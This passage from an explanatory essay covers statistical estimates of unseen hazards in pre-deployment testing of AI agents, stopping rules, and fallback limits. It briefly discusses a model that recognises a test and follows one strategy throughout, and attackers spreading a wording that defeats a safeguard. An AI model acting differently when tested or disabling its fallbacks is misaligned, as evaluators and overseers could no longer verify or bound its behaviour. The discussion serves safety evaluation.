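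This is reasonable because 40 of the 10,000 events are of a type that appears only once in the record, so each of those 40 would have been new if it had come last. *STADS* (2018), which applies the idea to software testing, notes that the inverse of this proportion gives the expected wait for a new type, here about 250 events.

The 0.4% is a share of hazardous events, not of sessions. If one session in 1,000 includes a hazardous event, a million sessions a day produce 1,000 events, of which about four will be of an unseen type. The percentage also depends on how finely the developer divides hazardous events into types. If "leaks private data" is a single type, fewer types will be seen only once than if there is a separate type for each kind of data and each tool.

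The estimate is also less exact than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error after $N$ events is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 10,000 events and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is about 5 percentage points, so the true figure is only guaranteed to be below about 5.5%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of common and rare types, and the actual error is usually much smaller. But a developer would need about 1.6 million events to guarantee an error of at most 0.4 points.

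Testers can use the same method before anything has gone wrong by counting new behaviours instead of new hazards. Software testers do this with paths through a program. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if they have exposed no error, the estimated chance of discovering a new path gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error. For an AI agent, testers might count new sequences of tool calls. But the same sequence can be harmless with one calendar and reveal a medical appointment with another, so they would have to count each sequence together with its context.

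### When to stop testing

Developers can easily misuse the first estimate by testing in batches of 3,000 sessions until one batch reveals nothing new. Suppose new hazards appear in 0.1% of sessions and are so varied that finding a few hardly changes the rate. Each batch then has a 5% chance of revealing no new hazards, but the chance that at least one batch in ten reveals none is 40%. A developer who stopped at the first such batch and reported 95% confidence would be overstating the evidence.

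*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way round this. After each session, testers record whether it contained a failure unlike any before, which they can define as one that none of their existing fixes would handle. An algorithm then updates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain an unseen failure. The bound holds at every step with the chosen level of confidence, so developers can check it as often as they like and stop testing once it is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

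This gives developers a reason to stop testing even without a complete list of hazards. They still have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and a new failure could be severe even if it is unlikely.

### Why new models and attackers break the estimates

All these estimates assume that future sessions will resemble the sampled ones. A new model can behave differently on the same tasks, so 3,000 clean sessions with the old model don't give the same bound for the new one. New tools and users cause the same problem. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between test tasks and real ones, such as too many short tasks in the test, but nobody can do this for uses that don't exist yet.

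Attackers can change how often a hazard occurs even if the model stays the same. Suppose a particular wording defeats a safeguard and appears by chance in one session in a billion. At a million sessions a day, it would appear about once every three years. But if someone posts it online, ten thousand people might try it the next day.

A model may also behave differently during a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that recognises a test and follows a single strategy throughout. Evaluators cannot learn more about its safety than that strategy reveals, even by combining many results. The paper also proves that if a harm is rare enough, a clean result from any test of feasible size is not informative evidence of safety. For example, if a harm occurs in one session in a million, 3,000 sessions will all be clean 99.7% of the time. If it never occurs,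 they will always be clean, so a clean result barely helps distinguish the two cases.

### Does the list have to be complete?

The best argument for demanding completeness is that some losses are irreversible. A developer who releases a system knowing that its hazard list is incomplete relies on the missing hazards being tolerable, without knowing what they are. Attackers will look for those hazards. If regulators accept incomplete lists, companies may also stop searching too early.

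But a requirement that nobody can prove they have met would either prevent every release or encourage false claims. A company could satisfy it on paper by narrowing its definition of a hazard. Other dangerous industries set limits on risk instead. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers more often set thresholds for what a model can do than for how likely harm is, so it is hard to tell whether the risk from unlisted hazards would be within their limits.

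An incomplete list of hazards is enough when a fallback limits the loss, whatever the cause. Hong and colleagues mention a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. If a company also limits total refunds to $5,000 a day and enforces that limit outside the agent, it can't lose more than that in a day's refunds, even through a fault or trick that nobody foresaw. Backups that the agent can't reach similarly limit the loss from deleted files. For losses like these, developers can reasonably release the agent, watch for new hazards and update the list.

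Leaks of private data are harder to handle because someone who has learned about a medical appointment can't be made to forget it. Limiting the number of recipients only reduces the damage. For such leaks, it is worth restricting the agent to a few tools and making the analysis complete relative to a model of those tools, as Doshi and colleagues did for the calendar agent.

For losses that could kill thousands of people, even a very small share of unseen hazards matters. In the earlier example, four events of an unseen type occur each day. If they continued at that rate and one in a million caused such a disaster, the risk would be about 1 in 700 a year, well above the level that the UK nuclear industry considers unacceptable for a single death. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and no developer could measure the true rate by testing. A fallback would have to work without knowledge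 of the hazard, and the AI system must not be able to disable it. Where no such fallback exists, the remaining option is to give agents very little autonomy or not use them at all, as Doshi and colleagues suggest for some high-stakes settings.
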